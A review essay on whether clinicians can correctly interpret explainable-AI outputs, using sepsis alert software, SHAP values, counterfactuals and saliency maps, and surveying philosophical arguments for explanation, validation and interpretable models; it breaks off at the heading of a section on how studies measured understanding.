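# Can clinicians understand the reasoning of AI models well enough to trust them? The evidence on clinician competence in explainable AI

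## What AI explanations show clinicians, and what understanding them requires

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that give people reasons for a model's output, or that build models whose workings people can read directly. In medicine, these methods mostly accompany clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a particular patient but leaves the decision to them. The hope is that seeing the reasons will let clinicians judge whether to follow the output. To do this, they must read the reasons correctly and use them to tell good advice from bad, an ability that few studies test directly.

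Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis alert from the company Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The clearance summary, reproduced by Innolitics (2026), describes software that monitors 115 items in a hospital patient's electronic record. When the software predicts sepsis within 24 hours, it adds a "Sepsis Risk High" flag to the record, with a summary of clinical factors that may have contributed. In the validation study, at four hospitals where about 3% of patients had sepsis, 11.7% of the flags were correct.

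Suppose a doctor on a medical ward opens a flagged record and finds three factors listed: a high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen), low blood pressure and fast breathing. She could have found all three values in the chart, so the list adds only the claim that they had something to do with the flag. To use that claim, she needs to know whether these values changed this patient's score or just tend to matter in general, how much each one changed it and compared with what kind of patient, and whether the same list would have appeared beside a false alarm. The screen may not show these things. About seven in eight flags in the validation study were false alarms, so a list that looks equally convincing beside true and false alarms would not help her much.

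### The main kinds of explanation

A list of contributing factors is usually a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for how much it changed the prediction. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) studied a sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), at a hospital in the northeastern United States. The developers of TREWS used a simple method to produce these numbers. They replaced one of the patient's values with the population average and measured how much the predicted risk changed. They repeated this for each value and put a star beside those that changed the risk most. Clinicians saw the stars but not the numbers. The stars reflected only the size of the change, so clinicians could not tell from a star whether a value had raised or lowered the risk.

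Other kinds of explanation give different information about the same model. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) used three kinds to explain a neural network's output to 39 nurses and physicians. The network predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Their example of an attribution gives a value of 4.5 to the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission. This means that the measurement's contribution was 4.5 standard deviations above the average contribution of all other measurements at all other times, so nobody can tell from the value alone how many points of risk it represents.

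The counterfactual explanation shows a changed version of the patient for whom the model would have given a different answer. A search procedure replaces as few of the patient's measurements as possible with values from other patients until the risk score drops out of the top 5%. In the example, the altered patient has a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. Staff give more oxygen to patients who need it, so the model can use a high oxygen setting as a sign of severe illness. A nurse who took the counterfactual as advice and turned the oxygen down would lower the score and could harm the patient.

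A readable rule takes the form IF these conditions hold, THEN this prediction follows. The rule in the same study has four conditions. Lactate must be above 1.4 at 20.4 hours, and at 25.8 hours delivered oxygen must be above 21, respiratory rate above 20 and heart rate above 92. While all four hold, changes to other measurements are unlikely to take the patient out of the top 5% of risk. The reader still has to know that ordinary air is 21% oxygen, which means that anyone on supplementary oxygen meets the oxygen condition.

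The usual explanation for an image is a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the areas that most influenced the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes how an earlier explanation method, LIME, handles images. LIME divides the image into patches, replaces some of them with the average of their neighbours, and records how the output changes. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, discusses saliency maps for two brain scans that a model correctly labelled as cancerous. The highlighted area roughly matched the tumour on one scan but covered the eyeball on the other.

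Some systems explain their output by showing similar past cases. They search an archive for the patients whose data are closest to the new patient's, by the model's own measure, and display those patients with their diagnoses or outcomes. This format feels natural to doctors because they are used to reasoning from earlier cases. But the model may judge similarity differently from the doctor. It might match two chest X-rays because the same machine took them, while the radiologist sees similar shadows in the lungs and assumes they were the reason for the match.

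The newest format is the written rationale, a few sentences of ordinary prose in which a language model gives reasons for its answer. Clinicians need no training to read it. However, the model generates the rationale the same way it generates any other text, and separate tests are needed to determine whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

### One patient or all patients, added afterwards or built in

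The examples so far are local explanations, which each account for the output on a single patient. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across all its patients, typically by ranking its inputs. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis and authorised by the FDA in 2024, has both. A doctor orders the test when she suspects infection, rather than receiving a running alert. It combines up to 22 measurements into a score from 0 to 100. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues found that procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection), respiratory rate and systolic blood pressure had the most influence across the 2,366 patients in the development group, while sodium came eighteenth. But the sample screen in the FDA's decision summary, for a patient with a score of 92, lists sodium fourth among the factors raising the patient's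 risk. That patient's sodium was 150, well above the normal range. A doctor relying on the global ranking would not have expected sodium to be so high on the list.

Global and local values can look alike but measure different things. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* presents a model that predicts death from sepsis. In that model, the ratio of C-reactive protein to albumin (two blood proteins) has a global value of 0.32 and, for one patient with a predicted mortality of 0.84, a local value of 0.31. The global value is the average size of the ratio's contribution across all patients, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. The local value is how much the ratio raised that one patient's score. A doctor therefore can't use a global ranking to explain why the model flagged a particular patient. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome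 Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* found that most of the 64 studies with some method of explanation gave a global ranking, and that few linked it to a treatment decision or to anything clinicians did.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. With a post-hoc explanation, a second procedure accounts for the model's output after the model has produced it. An interpretable model needs no second procedure, because a person can follow its actual calculation. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* classes logistic regression and decision trees as interpretable. The alert that TREWS replaced was even simpler. It fired whenever a patient met at least two criteria for body-wide inflammation and one for organ dysfunction, so anyone could check it by hand.

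Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations differ in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is always faithful. A post-hoc explanation is an approximation, and may be a poor one. The IF–THEN rule in the study by Brown and colleagues looks much like the old pencil-and-paper alert, but it describes how a neural network behaves for patients similar to one particular patient, and the next patient gets a different rule. A readable model is not necessarily a good one, though. Clinicians interviewed by Henry and colleagues thought the old rule-based alert was imprecise, and one called it "irritating".

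### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the attribution method that produces the ImmunoScore's list of factors and the one that sepsis researchers use most. Lundberg and Lee based it on a result from game theory about how to divide a team's winnings among players who earned them together. SHAP treats the patient's measurements as the players, and the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for that patient as the winnings.

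Let $F$ be the set of all inputs and $S$ any subset of them. Write $v(S)$ for the prediction one would expect from the model knowing only the inputs in $S$. The SHAP value of input $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when input $i$ is added to the inputs already known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when $i$ is revealed, across every order in which the patient's measurements could be revealed one at a time.

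A model that predicts sepsis from lactate and blood pressure might give a risk of 10% with neither input, 25% with lactate alone, 20% with blood pressure alone, and 45% with both. The inputs can be added in either order.

| Order of revealing | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then blood pressure | 25 − 10 = 15 | 45 − 25 = 20 | 35 |
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 45 − 20 = 25 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 35 |
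| Average (the SHAP value) | 20 | 15 | 35 |

SHAP assigns 20 points to lactate and 15 to blood pressure, which together account for the whole rise from 10% to 45%. Yet lactate never moved the prediction by 20 points in either order. Alone, lactate raises the predicted risk by 15 points and blood pressure by 10. The remaining 10 points appear only when both are abnormal, and SHAP splits them equally between the two. A doctor who sees "lactate +20, blood pressure +15" cannot tell that 10 of the 35 points come from the combination.

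Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to split a prediction into a sum that satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not shrink if the model changes so that the input's effect grows or stays the same in every combination of inputs. These are good rules for dividing up a prediction, but none of them concerns how a reader will interpret the result.

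In practice the numbers are estimates. With 22 inputs there are about 4.2 million subsets, so the ImmunoScore software uses 100 rounds of random simulation instead. Most models also can't make a prediction from lactate alone because they need a value in every field, so the procedure fills the gaps with values from other patients. A common shortcut ignores how measurements are related, and can therefore give the model combinations of lactate and blood pressure that no living patient has. Researchers at King's College London used a different method with a model that predicts hospital admission for patients with suspected sepsis. In *AI新方法或有助优化败血症急诊救治流程*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, Zhang (2026) says they vary a real patient's record only in ways that could happen in an actual emergency visit, then look for the steps whose change alters the prediction.

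Clinicians also need to know the baseline from which SHAP values are measured. For the ImmunoScore, it is the mean score of the development patients, all of whom doctors already suspected of having an infection and 32% of whom had sepsis. The FDA's sample screen lists a white cell count of 11.5 among the factors decreasing the patient's risk, although most laboratories would call that count normal or slightly raised, and a raised count points towards infection. It is probably listed there because 11.5 is unremarkable among people with suspected infection. The SHAP values are also in points of score, not percentages of risk. The FDA's summary warns users that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis.

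### What the numbers leave out

The 15 points for blood pressure describe what the model used. They do not mean that low blood pressure causes the sepsis. In the body the influence mostly runs the other way, because sepsis makes blood pressure fall. CHAI states that "XAI explains the model, not the world", and uses this case to show how easily a clinician can turn an attribution into a story about the patient. That story may be medically sound and still have no support from the explanation.

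The 15 points also do not mean that correcting the blood pressure would cut the patient's risk by 15 points. They do not even predict how the model's output would change. In the example, hiding the blood pressure from the model lowers its prediction by 20 points, from 45% to 25%. Entering a normal blood pressure instead would lower it by some other amount, which the four numbers do not determine. The effect on the patient is a separate question, because drugs called vasopressors can raise blood pressure while the infection continues. Vasopressor use is itself among the predictors that sepsis studies most often highlight, so treatment could even raise the model's score.

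Researchers often warn beside their results that SHAP values should not be interpreted causally. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning about models that often emphasised age, magnesium and variation in red blood cell size. It also acknowledges that some measurements in its data may date from after the admission in which the patient was diagnosed with sepsis. If a model relied on such measurements, a perfectly faithful SHAP plot would show its use of after-effects of sepsis. The ImmunoScore's developers compute "interventional" SHAP values, a term that can also mislead because the interventions are changes to the model's inputs inside a computer. Bhargava and colleagues describe the score's measurements as "causally related to sepsis", but support for that claim has to come from physiology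 and their choice of inputs, not from SHAP.

### The chain from explanation to oversight

A hospital can rely on its doctors to catch the alert's mistakes with the help of its explanations only if five conditions all hold.

| Condition | How it could fail with the sepsis flag | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | The list names blood pressure, but something else drove the score | The explanation method |
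| The clinician reads it correctly | She takes "+15" as the benefit of treating the blood pressure | The clinician's competence |
| She infers how the model behaves | She does not realise that the model leans on orders her colleagues have placed | The clinician's competence |
| She notices when the output is wrong | She accepts a flag on a patient whose blood pressure is always low | The clinician's competence |
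| She acts on what she noticed | She doubts the flag and treats anyway, because the protocol expects it | Time, authority and hospital rules |

The competence assumption is that clinicians can correctly interpret an AI explanation and use it to judge the model's output. It covers the three middle rows. A hospital can fully meet this assumption and still get no protection if the explanations are unfaithful or if nobody has time to act on a doubt. If each of the five conditions independently held 90% of the time, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

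Reading an explanation correctly is the easiest of the three to picture and test. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was, though a brief explanation cleared up most of the confusion. With such help, the task looks manageable. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) found correct readings in 98% of assessments.

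Understanding the model's behaviour requires much more, because a clinician must be able to infer how the model reaches its outputs and so predict when it will be wrong. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert used across many health systems, shows how hard this can be. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had largely learned to detect that doctors were worried. A doctor could read every explanation of the model correctly and still miss this, because the pattern shows up only across many patients and over time. Any model that takes clinicians' orders as inputs, as the Bayesian Health alert does, should be checked for the same risk. The ImmunoScore's developers deliberately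 excluded such inputs.

The brain scans show why noticing errors is a further step. The model that used the eyeball had given the right answer, so a radiologist who spotted this would have good grounds to distrust the model in future but none to reject that diagnosis. The opposite case, where the reasons are plausible but the answer is wrong, is more worrying for the doctor on the ward. High lactate and low blood pressure are sensible reasons to suspect sepsis, even when the patient turns out to have lost blood instead.

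Researchers measure understanding in two ways, and the results may differ. Self-rated understanding is a participant's own report, usually on an agreement scale. Brown and colleagues used such a scale to ask clinicians separately whether they understood the explanation and whether it improved their understanding of how the model made its predictions. Tested understanding is a score against correct answers, or success at a task that requires the understanding. Only tested understanding is direct evidence about the competence assumption, since someone who has misread "+15" may still feel they understand it. When the FDA created the device class for sepsis software in its letter to Prenosis (FDA, 2024), it listed "overreliance on the device or incorrect interpretation of device results" among the risks to health and required manufacturers to show that intended users can interpret the results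 correctly.

### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Much of the case for XAI concerns trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), which covers 82 user studies, opens by proposing that explanations could increase clinicians' "appropriate trust" and, with it, the adoption of AI. "Appropriate" is the more important word in that phrase.

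Trust is a clinician's willingness to depend on the software. The software is trustworthy if it performs well enough, for the patients and purpose in question, to deserve that dependence. Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. The clinicians who used TREWS came to trust it through experience, colleagues' recommendations and validation studies, though none fully understood its machine learning and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed thresholds. An attractive explanation could raise trust in a poor model without improving the model.

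Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. About 12 in every 100 flags from the Bayesian Health alert are correct. Suppose that following a flag means starting treatment for sepsis. A doctor who follows all 100 flags starts treatment on about 12 true flags and 88 false ones. This is over-reliance, or automation bias, which means following wrong advice when one's own judgement or the evidence would have been better. A doctor who dismisses all 100 is right about 88 times but misses every case of sepsis that the alert caught. She is right more often than the first doctor, but her reliance is not appropriate either, because she also responds to true and false flags in the same way. An explanation improves reliance only if doctors distinguish true flags from false ones better with it than without it, regardless of how it affects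 their trust.

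## The arguments over whether clinicians need to understand the model

People who write about medical AI disagree about whether a doctor needs an explanation when software flags a patient for sepsis. Some think she cannot use the flag safely, or discuss it honestly with the patient, without knowing what produced it. Others would rather give her good evidence that the software works. Critics of post-hoc explanations warn that they can make her feel she understands a model when she does not, and some would replace the model with one she can read. All of these views depend on beliefs about what clinicians can do, but their proponents mostly state those beliefs in passing.

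### Explanation as a condition of safe use

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) made the broadest case for explanations in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They examined clinical decision support from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives, then asked what four standard principles of medical ethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice) require of it. They concluded that software without explanations threatens all four.

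Amann and colleagues base their medical argument on the errors that remain after testing. Medical records contain mistakes and noise, so even a thoroughly validated model will sometimes be wrong at random. It will also be systematically wrong about patients who differ from those in its training data. If a doctor can see which inputs drove a prediction, she can check whether they make clinical sense, and so find out whether she or the model is wrong when they disagree. Amann and colleagues concede that this helps mostly with systematic errors, and they expect a random error to go unnoticed when it happens to match the doctor's own opinion.

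They add that physicians will rarely have time to work out why they disagree with a system, and conclude that an output without an explanation is not enough. But a doctor with no time to investigate a disagreement may have no time to study an explanation either, so the lack of time is also a reason to doubt that explanations would help.

Much of their case concerns patients. Before an MRI scan, a patient needs to know the main principles and risks, but not every technical detail. Amann and colleagues want doctors to be able to say at least as much about an AI system: what goes in, what comes out, and how it learned from examples. Patients also need to know which outcome the software prioritises, because a ranking of treatments by expected survival may serve a patient badly if she cares more about avoiding suffering. Amann and colleagues write that patients rely on the clinician's ability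 to understand the explanations and convey them accurately. This comes close to stating the competence assumption outright, but their paper is a conceptual analysis and does not test it.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defends a narrower requirement. A clinician who uses the output of a black box, a model too complex for anyone to follow, must receive an explanation "enabling her to understand why the output was produced". Holm's reason is shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. He uses an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an AI system ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. The doctor can describe the side effects and assure the patient that the system is very accurate, but she cannot explain why it ranked this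 operation above less drastic ones. Holm thinks the patient cannot deliberate properly without knowing that. He allows that validation alone may sometimes be enough when no such deliberation is needed.

### Validation instead of explanation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, had already answered arguments like this one. They say the doctor has to explain the treatments and what they would mean for the patient, but does not have to explain the algorithm. If software offers a single recommendation and leaves the patient no choice, they blame the lack of options, which a ranked list of suitable treatments with their risks would fix even if the model stayed opaque. This argument is half right, because a good surgeon can explain what medicine knows about both operations without the model's help. But if the evidence generally favours the smaller operation, the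 model's ranking deserves attention only if it reflects something unusual about this patient, and the surgeon cannot tell whether it does.

Their main argument is that explanations cannot be the source of a doctor's trust. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque algorithm, and a second program draws a heat map to explain it. The doctor now has an appealing picture that she believes shows how the algorithm works. But she understands the program that drew the map no better than the original algorithm, so she now has to decide whether to trust that program instead. The argument is weaker when the procedure that produces the explanation is simple. For example, anyone can follow how TREWS assigned its stars, even if the model behind them is opaque.

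Durán and Jongsma would base trust on the reliability of the process, a view they call computational reliabilism. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses has mostly produced trustworthy results so far, staff have good reason to believe its next one. Evidence of its reliability can come from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, a record of successes and failures in use, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma would also count transparency as evidence, though they are inconsistent about how much it matters. They write in their abstract that reliabilism does not require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient". Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that they leave the standards too vague. Their formal definition only requires a reliable system to perform better than an unreliable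 one, so a slight improvement on a very poor model could qualify.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw "reasons for fear". They argued that having good grounds to believe a result does not settle how to act on it. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a preterm baby. Doctors who accept that prediction could still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would think it safer to wait for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

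Under reliabilism, therefore, clinicians don't need to know how the software works, just as doctors use MRI scanners responsibly without being able to explain them fully. They do need to know the software's limits and weigh its result against everything else they know. Whether they can know the limits depends on what the testers measured. For example, the Epic Sepsis Model's headline accuracy did not show that the model performed much worse before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

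### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The most persuasive argument for relying on validation is an analogy with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium in mood disorders is still uncertain. Doctors have also made mistakes by relying on plausible mechanisms. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. As Holm reports, defenders of validation conclude that if good trials are enough for an unexplained drug, they should be enough for an unexplained algorithm.

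Grote doubts that a model's results carry over from one hospital to another as well as a drug's do. The next hospital may have different patients, label its data differently or use different cameras, and performance can drop even between hospitals in the same city. At a hospital in Thailand, a model for diabetic eye disease could not grade many images because of poor lighting, although it had outperformed specialists during training. Philosophers also dispute how far the results of drug trials carry over, so this is partly a difference of degree. A hospital can reduce the problem by testing the model on its own patients.

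A deeper difference is what the doctor has to judge. A drug trial establishes an average benefit, and the drug itself provides no prediction about the patient who takes it. Sepsis alert software makes a new prediction about each patient, and the hospital expects the doctor to catch the false ones. Researchers could run a trial that compares wards with and without the software. The result would include the effects of every alert that doctors rightly or wrongly ignored, so the hospital could use it to decide whether to buy the software, but a doctor couldn't use it to decide which alerts to ignore.

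For that decision, a validation study gives her only the overall share of flags that were correct, say 12%, which is the same for every flag. To do better, she needs a clue that is more common with true flags than with false ones. Suppose a clue appears with 60% of true flags and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 flags, about 7 of the 12 true ones and 18 of the 88 false ones would have the clue. A flag with the clue would then be right about 29% of the time, and a flag without it about 6%. If the clue were equally common with true and false flags, both figures would be 12%.

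An explanation could supply such a clue, but so could examining the patient, which requires no insight into the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) points out that COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes no account of how serious the current crime is. Judges have to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, and many may not know that the score leaves it out. The doctor, in turn, may not know what the model has already counted. If her clue is a high lactate and the model has already used it, raising her estimate from 12% to 29% counts the lactate twice. To avoid this she needs to know what the model takes into account, and a list of its inputs would tell her that without any explanation of the individual flag.

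Laboratory tests are a better comparison for AI models than drugs are, because they also give a separate result for each patient. Amann and colleagues observe that scientists know the chemistry behind a test but cannot explain any individual result. Doctors cope by learning when a test misleads, such as when red cells burst in a blood sample and raise the potassium reading. If developers could list when a model is likely to mislead, doctors could use it much as they use a laboratory test. But a model can also fail for reasons nobody anticipated. Grote cites models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays partly from text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders.

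### False understanding and a second source of error

Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports on a sharp attack on post-hoc explanations, which Boris Babic and colleagues published in *Science* in 2021. In the methods they criticise, a simpler, readable function imitates the outputs of the black box that makes the actual predictions. Babic and colleagues call the supposed benefit "fool's gold", because the reasons shown to users may have had nothing to do with the prediction. They say users gain only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing the model better. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a contradictory explanation. They also doubt that explanations help to establish who is accountable for a mistake, since an investigator might have to piece together partial explanations of several black boxes.

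Holm describes one way the false impression can arise. A heat map marks part of a lung as important without showing what about it mattered, so the doctor supplies the reason herself, probably whatever she would have looked for anyway. Grote writes that saliency maps show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". In Rudin's example, which uses a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the map of the evidence for a flute.

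These problems would not harm a clinician who treated the heat map as a rough hint. The charge that heat maps give a false sense of understanding holds only if clinicians feel that they understand more than they do. Establishing this requires comparing clinicians' self-rated understanding with their tested understanding, which an analysis of heat maps cannot do.

Rudin adds that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" somewhere. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the model. Anyone looking for a fault therefore has to check two models. Suppose the model is right for 90 patients in 100 and the explanation is faithful for 90 in 100, independently. Then 9 patients get a right answer with an unfaithful explanation, and 1 gets a wrong answer with an unfaithful explanation. Even if the doctor could spot every unfaithful explanation, rejecting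 those outputs would mean rejecting nine right answers for each wrong one. Rudin's argument fits explanations that imitate the whole model better than it fits SHAP, which isn't meant to replace the model. A SHAP value can be exactly right about what it measures and still mislead, for example by hiding the part of the risk that comes from lactate and blood pressure together.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, whom Holm quotes, reach a practical conclusion close to that of Durán and Jongsma. They would justify using a model by validating it "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible" rather than by explaining single outputs. They still see a use for explanations while developers are building a system, and most of the other writers agree. One X-ray model had learned to recognise the word "portable" on the image, which revealed the type of scanner, and even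 Rudin writes that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. But a developer can study explanations for thousands of patients over several weeks, while a doctor on the ward has perhaps a few minutes to study the explanation for one patient.

### The defence of post-hoc explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model but denies that this makes them useless.

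Their first claim is that an approximation can give functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how the output will change when the inputs change. Holm's example of a useful falsehood is the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that do not attract one another and still predicts how pressure rises with temperature. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's predictions of a model's outputs, and they argue that this ability helps a doctor decide how much weight to give an output. However, a doctor rarely knows where an explanation stops holding, whereas physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure and low temperature. A doctor who can predict the model's outputs may also be unable to predict its mistakes. For example, they may know that a higher lactate would raise the score without realising that the score is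 wrong about a patient who has lost blood.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. They cite an experiment in which radiologists with saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions, and were better both at following correct predictions and at overruling wrong ones. If that result held generally, explanations would help clinicians judge when to rely on a model, even if no one could show that they understood it. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments found the opposite, and that researchers do not yet understand well when explanations help.

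Explanations can also help clinicians justify their decisions, especially alongside what the authors call "institutional explanations", such as who designed the system and what its designers did to avoid bias. The authors note that a justification can be good without being the real reason. For example, a manager who fears for his own position may reject a proposal by citing the budget, and a lack of money is a good reason whatever his motive. But they admit that such a reason is a poor guide to action, because the manager would still refuse if the money appeared. Similarly, with the sepsis flag, a high lactate helps to justify treatment whether or not it drove the score, but the doctor could already see the lactate in the chart.

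Hatherley and colleagues argue that opacity causes several problems, which need different solutions. A clinician who cannot follow a model may lack grounds for accepting its output, fail to notice that it discriminates against some patients, or have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. Accuracy figures may provide grounds for accepting the output without solving the other two problems. On this view, saliency maps could help radiologists overrule a model's mistakes even if they were shown not to reveal bias. This is a modest defence of explanations, and it still depends on capable clinicians. Hatherley and colleagues call skilled users and effective oversight "vital".

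Some of the dispute comes from a problem that affects any explanation. According to Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes (2025), in *Explainable AI in medicine*, an explanation has to be accurate and its user has to be able to understand it, but meeting one demand makes it harder to meet the other. A busy doctor can't use a full account of a neural network, and a list of three factors leaves out most of what the network did.

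### Models that a clinician can read

Rudin would avoid this tension by using models short enough to read. She argues that, contrary to common belief, such models need not be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful entries such as age or blood pressure. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models, finding faults in the data and trying again.

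One way to find a readable model is to make size part of the target:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{\text{cases that } f \text{ misclassifies}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f) \right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of candidate models, such as lists of IF–THEN rules, $n$ is the number of training cases, and the size is the number of rules. The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. If it is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, but the CORELS algorithm solved it in under a minute for data on reoffending from Broward County, Florida. The resulting list has three rules, about age, sex and earlier offences, and its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype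 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin assumes that the user of a short model will read it, notice what it leaves out and adjust for it. That is easier than interpreting SHAP values, but it still takes knowledge. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A readable model would show that pattern, but a doctor who did not know about the extra care might take it as a fact about asthma and send an asthmatic patient home.

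Grote favours interpretable models but doubts that simple ones can do every job. The breakthroughs in diagnosing disease from images all used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and he does not expect decision trees to match them. He therefore distinguishes "strong" interpretability, where the whole model is simple, from "moderate" interpretability, where developers build readable parts into a deep network. One such network examines mammograms by comparing regions of the image with typical examples of tumour margins. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 at telling malignant from benign lesions, and the network scored about 0.07 lower. Grote also asks whether a highlighting component built into the network's last layers is more faithful to the model's reasoning than one added afterwards. If it is not, moderate interpretability has the same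 weakness as post-hoc explanation.

Even a simple kind of model, such as a decision tree, is hard to follow when it has six hundred branches. Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot glitches in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in. This is a problem for Rudin's argument, which depends on people finding faults in models they can read. Grote still prefers a model with stable, well-understood behaviour to one that performs brilliantly in some conditions but fails badly in others. Babic and colleagues would accept a less accurate but readable model for decisions such as who gets dialysis when there are too few machines, because everyone could then see that the procedure is fair.

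### Whether doctors can explain themselves

Defenders of opaque models often point out that doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements either. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues note that experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, and can be biased and overconfident, yet medicine relies on them. Durán and Jongsma see no reason to hold software to a higher standard than people.

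This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete account of how a model works, but it does not show that a doctor can treat a model like a colleague. She can ask a colleague whether he would change his mind if he knew that the patient's blood pressure was always low, and judge his answer. He also had similar training, so she has some idea of the mistakes he is likely to make. A model's mistakes may be stranger. Grote notes that deep learning models tend to rely on the texture of an image where people rely on shape.

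Hospitals also check doctors' judgements with second opinions, case reviews and licensing, none of which requires an account of the doctor's thinking. If these checks are why medicine can tolerate doctors whose reasoning is opaque, then the comparison is a reason to build similar checks for software. It also casts doubt on explanations, because people who describe their own reasoning inaccurately may be no better at interpreting a model's.

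### What the evidence has to settle

Some of this disagreement is about values, so experiments can't settle it. For example, a patient who is advised to have both breasts removed may deserve to know why, even if hearing the reason brings no benefit. Much of the rest depends on facts about clinicians.

The arguments made by Amann and colleagues and by Holm depend on clinicians reading explanations correctly, since a doctor who misreads one will check the wrong thing and tell the patient something false. Babic and colleagues predict that explanations will raise clinicians' confidence more than their understanding. Studies can show whether this is true by comparing how well clinicians say they understand an explanation with how well they do when tested on it.

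Clinicians might read an explanation correctly and still make the same decisions. The safety argument requires that explanations help clinicians catch more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. A fair experiment therefore has to include wrong outputs. It also has to compare decisions made with an explanation to decisions made with only the output and the model's accuracy figures, because Durán and Jongsma think those figures are enough for trust. Part of the defence by Hatherley and colleagues would still hold even if clinicians made better decisions but answered every question about the model incorrectly.

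Rudin's proposal should be tested by comparing a readable model with a black box that comes with an explanation. If the readable model is less accurate, clinicians would have to correct its mistakes well enough to make up the difference. Durán and Jongsma's position, which relies on validation, depends on whether a model stays accurate in a new hospital and whether the clinicians there know where it does not. If they don't know, the position fails by its own standard, however accurate the model is on average.

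## How studies have measured clinicians' understanding

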